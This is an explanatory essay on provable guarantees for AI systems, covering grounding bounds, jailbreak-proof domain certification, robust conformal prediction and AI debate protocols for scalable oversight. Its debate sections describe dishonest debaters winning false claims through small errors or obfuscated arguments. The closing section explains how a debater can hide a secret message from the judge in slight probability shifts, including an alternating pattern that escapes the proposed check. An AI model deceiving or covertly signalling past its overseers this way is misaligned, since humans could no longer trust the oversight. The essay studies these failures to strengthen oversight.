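If both errors are 10%, the precision is at least 80%. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit of information. At 80% precision, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text must carry at least 0.28 bits about the answer.

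Deiseroth and colleagues trained models on both versions as well as on the original documents. For Llama-3.2-1B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ordinary fine-tuning gave 98% completeness but only 26% soundness, with zero bits of information guaranteed. The new training gave 90% for both, with 0.31 bits guaranteed. Accuracy with the original documents was similar, at 83% compared with 80%. The guarantee covers only questions that the model answers correctly from the full document.

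Under the paper's definition of soundness, Arthur passes Morgana's test by declining or by answering correctly. A model that answered everything correctly from memory would therefore make neither kind of error, and we would wrongly credit the documents with a full bit of information. Parcalabescu uses a stricter definition, under which only declining counts as a pass.

The result also depends on how good Morgana is. The formula implies that a weak Morgana makes the bound less cautious, although Parcalabescu writes that it only makes the bound more cautious. Suppose Arthur's completeness error is 10%, and the best possible Morgana would fool Arthur 30% of the time, but the tested one does so only 10% of the time. We would then report 0.28 bits when the formula supports only 0.07. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) explains that the idealised version of the original guarantee, for image classifiers,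 assumes that Morgana plays optimally. Parcalabescu reports that the sentences the programs chose agreed closely with an exhaustive search, which makes a large gap between the tested Morgana and the best possible one less likely.

In a practical test, the training seemed to help. Aleph Alpha asked models whether the files on a German pipeline project met various legal conditions. In 22 of 100 cases, the files didn't settle the question. A model with the new training recognised this in 20 of them, compared with 11 for the same model without it and 16 for the best of four leading commercial models. Each model answered only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

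None of this guarantees that an answer is true. If the contract in the example contained a misprint and gave the buyer 20 days, a perfectly grounded model would wrongly answer that the notice was in time. Parcalabescu acknowledges this limit. The error rates are also averages over a test set, so they can't show that any particular answer came from its document.

### A guarantee for every prompt

All the guarantees described so far can fail if someone chooses a prompt to break them. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. It is meant to keep a specialised chatbot, such as one for medical questions, from answering questions on other subjects.

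Their method, VALID, uses a large language model L and a small "guide" model G trained only on text about the permitted topic. The large model proposes a reply y to the prompt x. VALID accepts the reply if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ k · N,

where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a constant that the developer chooses. Otherwise the large model tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system declines.

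The proof is short. In any one attempt, the system can output y only if L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), and it does so with probability L(y|x). Over T attempts, the total probability is therefore at most

2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear in this bound because the guide never receives it. The guide's sensitivity to the prompt is therefore L = 0, so the certificate doesn't depend on how much the prompt changes. It covers a long jailbreak as well as a typo.

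For a 20-token reply with k = 5 and T = 1, 2ᵏᴺ is about 10³⁰. If the reply is about tax fraud and the medical guide gives its tokens a typical probability of 0.1%, G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻³⁰. If the reply is medical and the typical probability is 5%, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the reply's probability.

A strict certificate can lower a model's test score, because VALID also rejects some good replies. Without VALID, a medical model scored 73.4% on a standard test. The score fell to 66.7% when the chance of each off-topic reply in the researchers' sample had to be at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰. These bounds apply to each exact reply separately. Since there are vastly more than 100,000 possible off-topic replies, a limit of 10⁻⁵ on each doesn't limit the overall chance of getting an off-topic reply.

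The certificate covers whether a response is on topic, not whether it is true. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The guide would assign that reply the same probability if the user had asked how often to shower, where it would be wrong. They also expect a small guide to be poor at distinguishing similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID could accept dangerous medical advice as readily as good advice.

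### Adding a sensitivity bound to conformal prediction

A sensitivity bound is more useful when another method already provides a guarantee about the truth. Conformal prediction provides one for ordinary inputs, but an attacker can break it by altering the inputs slightly. Thomas Massena and colleagues use a Lipschitz bound to restore the guarantee in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*.

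Suppose the score of every label has Lipschitz constant L, and q is the usual conformal threshold. For 90% of new pictures, the correct label's score is at most q. Moving a picture by at most ε can raise that score by at most L·ε. If we raise the threshold to q + L·ε, the prediction set still contains the correct label for at least 90% of pictures, whatever the attacker does within that distance.

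Massena and colleagues divide the network's output for each label by a temperature T, then apply a sigmoid to get the score. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so if each output has Lipschitz constant 1, the score has constant L = 1/(4T). With T = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, L is 5 and the threshold rises by 0.1. If the original threshold q is 0.80, the robust set includes a label with a score of 0.85, which the standard set would leave out.

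This guarantee depends on correct calibration labels to be about the truth. If someone had shifted every label by one class, the sets would include the wrong class just as reliably. Exchangeability extends the success rate from the labelled pictures to new ones, and the Lipschitz bound extends it from new pictures to altered copies of them. The user has to choose ε and know that changes of that size don't alter the right answer.

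On ImageNet, with a target of 90% and ε = 0.02, the robust sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and included the correct one 97.4% of the time. CAS, a rival method based on randomized smoothing, returned all 1,000 labels for every picture, which guarantees that the correct label is included but gives the user no information. It also took 7.9 seconds per picture, compared with 0.012 seconds for the robust sets. CAS was tested on only 500 pictures, but on a sample that small the robust sets still averaged 118.5 labels, close to the 111 in the main test.

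A set of 111 labels is still too large to be useful for most purposes. The radius ε is also tiny, since brightening a whole photograph by one level changes the image 76 times as much as ε allows.

Massena and colleagues also use the bound to audit ordinary conformal sets without enlarging them. On another set of labelled pictures, they measure the share whose correct label scores at most q − L·ε. No attack of size ε can push those labels out of their sets, so after a correction for sampling error, this share is a lower limit on how often the sets contain the correct label under attack. The result holds for all values of ε at once. They also found that an earlier guarantee of this kind was invalid because its proof used the calibration data twice.

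Their method covers only Euclidean distance and excludes networks with attention, and therefore nearly all current language models. Smoothing works on networks with attention. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) describes the prediction sets from an early smoothing method as often too large. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) has since reduced the number of noisy copies needed to one per input.

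In principle, the same shift could protect conformal factuality. If small changes to a prompt can raise a claim's confidence score by at most 0.05, we could raise the threshold in the earlier example from 0.70 to 0.75. But changing the prompt can also make the model write different claims, which a bound on the old claims' scores doesn't cover. We would also need a bound on how the whole answer changes.

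Larger changes in probability require larger shifts in the cut-off. In an illustration by Hu and Su, a conformal set includes every answer with a probability of at least 42%, and the invented conversation lowers the right answer's probability from 55% to 25%. To allow for a fall of 30 percentage points, we would have to lower the cut-off to 12%, which would let many more wrong answers into the set. We would also need a proof that no such conversation could lower the probability further, and no language model has a sensitivity bound tight enough to prove this for several added messages.

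## What does bounded sensitivity do for truth in AI debate?

Debate relies on a judge for its link to the truth, whereas conformal prediction relies on labelled examples. In a debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise models on work too complex for people to check in full. The hope is that a person who cannot check a long argument can still check the one step on which the models disagree.

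Some debate protocols need a sensitivity bound, which limits how much a conclusion can change when the human judgements behind it change slightly. This bound applies to the reasoning under dispute, not to the debaters' networks, whose Lipschitz constants could be as large as 10²⁶⁴.

### Checking one step of a long argument

In the simplest case, people always give the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. The first debater, Alice, writes out every step of the argument. The second, Bob, points to a step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that a constant number of human judgements is enough, however long the argument is.

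The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of about a million logic gates can carry out the computation, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate that Bob points to, and the other three are enough to check it. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves fuzzy human judgements to later work.

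Real judgements are usually fuzzy. If we ask 100 people whether a study has a clear flaw, perhaps 75 will say yes. The step then has a probability instead of a definite answer, and Alice can be slightly wrong at every step without being clearly wrong at any.

The 2023 protocol therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. Let J and J′ be two judges whose probabilities of answering yes differ by at most ε on every question. The computation is K-Lipschitz at J if, for every such J′,

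|P(verdict is yes with J) − P(verdict is yes with J′)| ≤ K · ε.

The value of K depends on how the computation combines the judgements. Suppose it asks T yes-or-no questions. If it picks one at random and copies the answer, K is 1. If it takes a majority vote and each answer is yes with probability 2/3, K is at most 6, because the verdict can't change from yes to no until that probability falls by 1/6. If that probability is 1/2 instead, K is about 0.8·√T. A computation that outputs yes only if all T answers are yes can have a K close to T.

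### The protocol

Alice's position is that the computation outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. The rules set d = ⌈150K⌉, which is 150K rounded up to a whole number. The debate then goes through the computation one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and subtract 1 if the total is above 1. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The result is uniformly random as long as one debater chooses at random, so the other can't steer it.
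3. Bob may stop the debate and challenge p. The judge then collects 192·d²·ln 100 human judgements on that step. Alice loses if the share of yes answers differs from p by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise.
4. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The computation is a plan for reviewing the literature, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear flaws. One debater, Alice, excludes a study and states that people would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If the other debater, Bob, objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw. For every other step, the debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would answer.

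An honest Alice wins with probability at least 60% when the claim is true, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 40% when it is false. This gap is modest, but taking the majority result of about 100 debates would reduce the chance of a wrong outcome to about 2%.

### What a disputed step costs

The number of judgements depends on K but not on the length of the argument.

| K | d | Tolerance, 1/(4d) | Judgements on the disputed step |
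|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.17 percentage points | 19.9 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.017 percentage points | 1.99 billion |

A computation ten times as sensitive needs a tolerance ten times as small, so estimating each probability takes a hundred times as many samples.

These numbers are much larger than necessary because the proof uses convenient constants. With d = 10K and a sharper formula for sampling error, the same argument gives an honest Alice at least a 54% chance of winning with a true claim and a dishonest Alice at most a 49% chance with a false one. For K = 1, the judge would then need about 15,000 judgements, which is still a lot for one step. The smaller gap would also require repeating the debate more times.

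Every computation with T steps meets the condition with K = T. If two judges differ by at most ε on each question, we can match their random choices so that their answers differ at any one step with probability at most ε. The chance that they differ anywhere in the T steps is then at most T·ε.

But the protocol saves no human effort when K = T. For a computation with 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 20 trillion human judgements on a single disputed step, while people could carry out the whole computation with at most 1,000 judgements. The protocol saves human effort on long computations only if K grows more slowly than √T. A majority vote among evenly divided people narrowly fails to meet this condition.

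### Where the proof needs the condition

As long as Bob doesn't object, the debate runs the computation exactly, but with a substitute judge whose probabilities are the ones Alice stated. An honest Bob objects to any clear error, so the probabilities he accepts are almost certainly within 1/d of the real ones. The Lipschitz condition then limits the effect of these errors on the verdict to K/d, at most 1/150. The real judge would support a false claim at most a third of the time, and the substitution raises that by less than one percentage point. Allowances for sampling error make up the rest of the 40%.

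If we ignore the condition, Alice can win with a false claim without making any step that Bob could successfully challenge. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it passes 2,000 checks, and people would pass it on each one with probability 99.9%. The plan passes all of them only 13.5% of the time, so the right verdict is no. If we set d = 150, Alice can state a probability of 100% at every check. Each statement is off by 0.1 percentage points, which is within the 0.17-point tolerance, but together they imply that the plan is certain to pass.

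K for this computation is about 865, so the rules would have required a d of about 130,000 and some 15 trillion judgements on a disputed check. That is far too many for a plan with only 2,000 checks.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

In this protocol, Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every part of the code works. Recursive debate is much shorter. Alice splits a claim into a few subclaims, Bob chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this with the disputed subclaim until a person can judge the one that remains.

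A dishonest Alice can exploit this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and Alice argues that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and makes ten subclaims, each saying that one range contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one subclaim must be false. But to know which one, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in debate experiments.

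*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks the subclaim on which Bob's probability seems most wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Her reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error, and it is negative if she names the wrong direction. In most rounds, the rules measure the error by checking Bob's probability for a claim against his probabilities for its subclaims. In the last round, they use human judgement.

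If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% probability of being true and also state that exactly one is false, because the protocol asks for a joint distribution over all ten answers. Under that distribution, the original claim is certainly false even though each subclaim is probably true. When Alice picks a subclaim, it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's error falls to about one point, so Alice earns very little.

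### Why an honest prover needs stability

An honest Alice wins by exposing Bob's errors, so those errors must not become too small to matter as Alice splits the claim. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. This must hold however the errors in the subclaims' answers are coordinated. The condition plays much the same role as the K-Lipschitz condition but applies to one split at a time.

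Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim is false only if at least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, are wrong. If Bob spreads the doubt evenly, he must give each of the 60 a 25% probability of being wrong to make the claim certainly false, so ρ is 4. If no study has more than a 5% probability of being wrong, the claim fails with probability at most 4 × 5% = 20%.

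Suppose Bob's probability for the main claim is wrong by 40 percentage points. If his probabilities for the studies are consistent with it, at least one of them must be wrong by at least 10 points. An honest Alice picks that study and splits the claim about it with the same stability. If Bob stays consistent, some probability in the next round must be wrong by at least 2.5 points. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so Bob loses just as much for the smaller error. He can avoid these losses only by switching to accurate probabilities, but then Alice earns a reward for the inconsistency.

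Without stability, an honest Alice can lose. Suppose a claim is true only if 100 subclaims are all true, and they are. Bob can give each subclaim a 99% probability and state that exactly one is false. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim. The protocol can't reject his answer, because it would be correct if Alice had hidden one false subclaim among the 100.

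Alice chooses how to split the claim, so she needs only one stable argument for it, even if other arguments for it are fragile. She must also be able to answer every subclaim that comes up. For some true claims, the only arguments Alice can find may be unstable, as with a mathematical proof in which every step is essential, and the protocol then rejects the claim even though it is true.

### Why a dishonest prover still loses

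The guarantee against false claims doesn't require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with only moderately more computing power gives probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average, so she can't gain much by pointing out errors. The proof doesn't use the rate at which errors pass from subclaims to the main claim, so it also holds for unstable arguments.

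The only remaining reward is the first one, which depends on how well Alice's answer agrees with Bob's initial estimate. If Alice answers 70% of questions correctly, her expected total reward is at most 70% of what an always honest Alice is guaranteed, plus a small term that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. Training that maximises the reward should therefore favour correct answers.

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but a working system would have to find one through training. The proof builds Bob by repeatedly correcting any difference from the truth that Alice could detect. According to the paper, nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The bound on Bob's computing power also rises eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice couldn't submit all 90 drug studies at once. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, so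 it can fail on a particular one.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this with a definition that limits the overall probability that each subclaim's answer is wrong.

### A successor that checks stability directly

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these gaps. It shows that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries an algorithm must make. This quantity is the solution to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and the same program gives Bob a strategy.

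In the protocol, Alice splits the claim and answers every subclaim. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the split, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks the next subclaim to debate at random, using probabilities from the linear program. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim.

In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 60 studies that Alice counts as favourable, each with equal probability. If the main claim is false, at least 15 of those 60 answers are false, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking a false one. Over five levels with ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false claim. Running about 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of catching it, and each debate would need at most one human judgement. With 90 subclaims at every split, checking everything would take 5.9 billion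 judgements.

Bob needs to understand only the structure of the argument, not which subclaims are false. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. If every split in the five-level example has a sensitivity of at least 4, reaching the right verdict 90% of the time takes at least 819 judgements.

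The limit again makes some true claims lose. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a mistake in any one of those 50 would overturn the majority, so the sensitivity is 50. Alice then loses immediately under a limit of 4, even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that we should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and can't survive one mistake. That is reasonable for empirical evidence, but a rejected claim may still be true.

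No published work appears to have tested either protocol on language models as of late 2026. Earlier experiments with simpler debates gave some evidence that debate helps weak models judge the answers of stronger ones, but did not test the stability condition. For future experiments, the prover-estimator paper recommends giving the debaters different roles, asking Bob for explicit probabilities and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

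### The judge remains the source of truth

In all these protocols, a true answer means one that follows from human judgements. Suppose 90% of raters wrongly consider a flawed study sound. Alice wins the challenge if she states 90%, and loses it if she correctly says the study is unsound. Debate will therefore tend to confirm misconceptions that most people share.

Bounded sensitivity helps when the judges are nearly right about every question. If their probabilities are all within two percentage points of the ideal ones and K is 6, the verdict's probability is within 12 points of the ideal. But the bound depends on ε, the judges' largest error on any question. If they are reliably wrong about one question, ε is close to 100 points, and for any K of 1 or more the bound allows any verdict. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work with a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions.

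Occasional wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate harm during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts and never see the right answers. It proves that, for any number *k*, there are tasks that debaters can learn with at most *k* mistakes if every verdict is reliable, but where each wrong verdict can cause on the order of *k* more. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a wrong label need only add about one mistake in the long run. Training can therefore be very sensitive to a few large errors in judgement even when the debate itself is stable against small ones.

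### Correct verdicts with hidden messages

Debaters may also influence the judge without making the verdict wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe something, true or false, that nobody asked about.

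The analysis uses the doubly-efficient protocol. Alice has a secret yes-or-no fact and adds a small amount Δ to every stated probability if the fact is true, or subtracts Δ if it is false. When Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes. But the amount of information about the fact in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²·T, until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty about the fact. The theorem assumes that the fact is uncertain beforehand and that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%.

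Leaked information builds up over a debate as evidence of a coin's bias builds up over repeated tosses. A bias of Δ shifts the number of heads in T tosses by Δ·T, while chance alone shifts it by about √T, so even a tiny bias starts to show once Δ²·T reaches about 1. For K = 1, the limit on Δ is about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²·T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. With its published constants, the protocol begins to save human judgements only at 20 million steps. Both step counts grow with K², so any debate long enough to save human judgements is also long enough to leak a good deal of information.

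The Lipschitz condition ensures that small errors don't affect the verdict, so Alice can use them to send a message with almost no penalty.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent drift as well as a single error. The judge estimates the human probabilities for the last W steps and averages the signed differences between those estimates and the probabilities Alice stated. Alice loses if the average is at least 1/(4d·√W) in either direction. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, but an Alice who shifts every probability by 1/(d·√W) or more wins at most 1 time in 150.

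The window must cover 256 steps to catch a shift of 1/(16d). For K = 1, the judge would then need about 11 billion judgements, more than 500 times as many as for an ordinary challenge. Catching a shift half as large requires a window four times as long.

The check also works only against shifts in a constant direction. Alice could add Δ on odd steps and subtract it on even ones when the fact is true, and do the reverse when it is false. The differences would cancel in the average, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.
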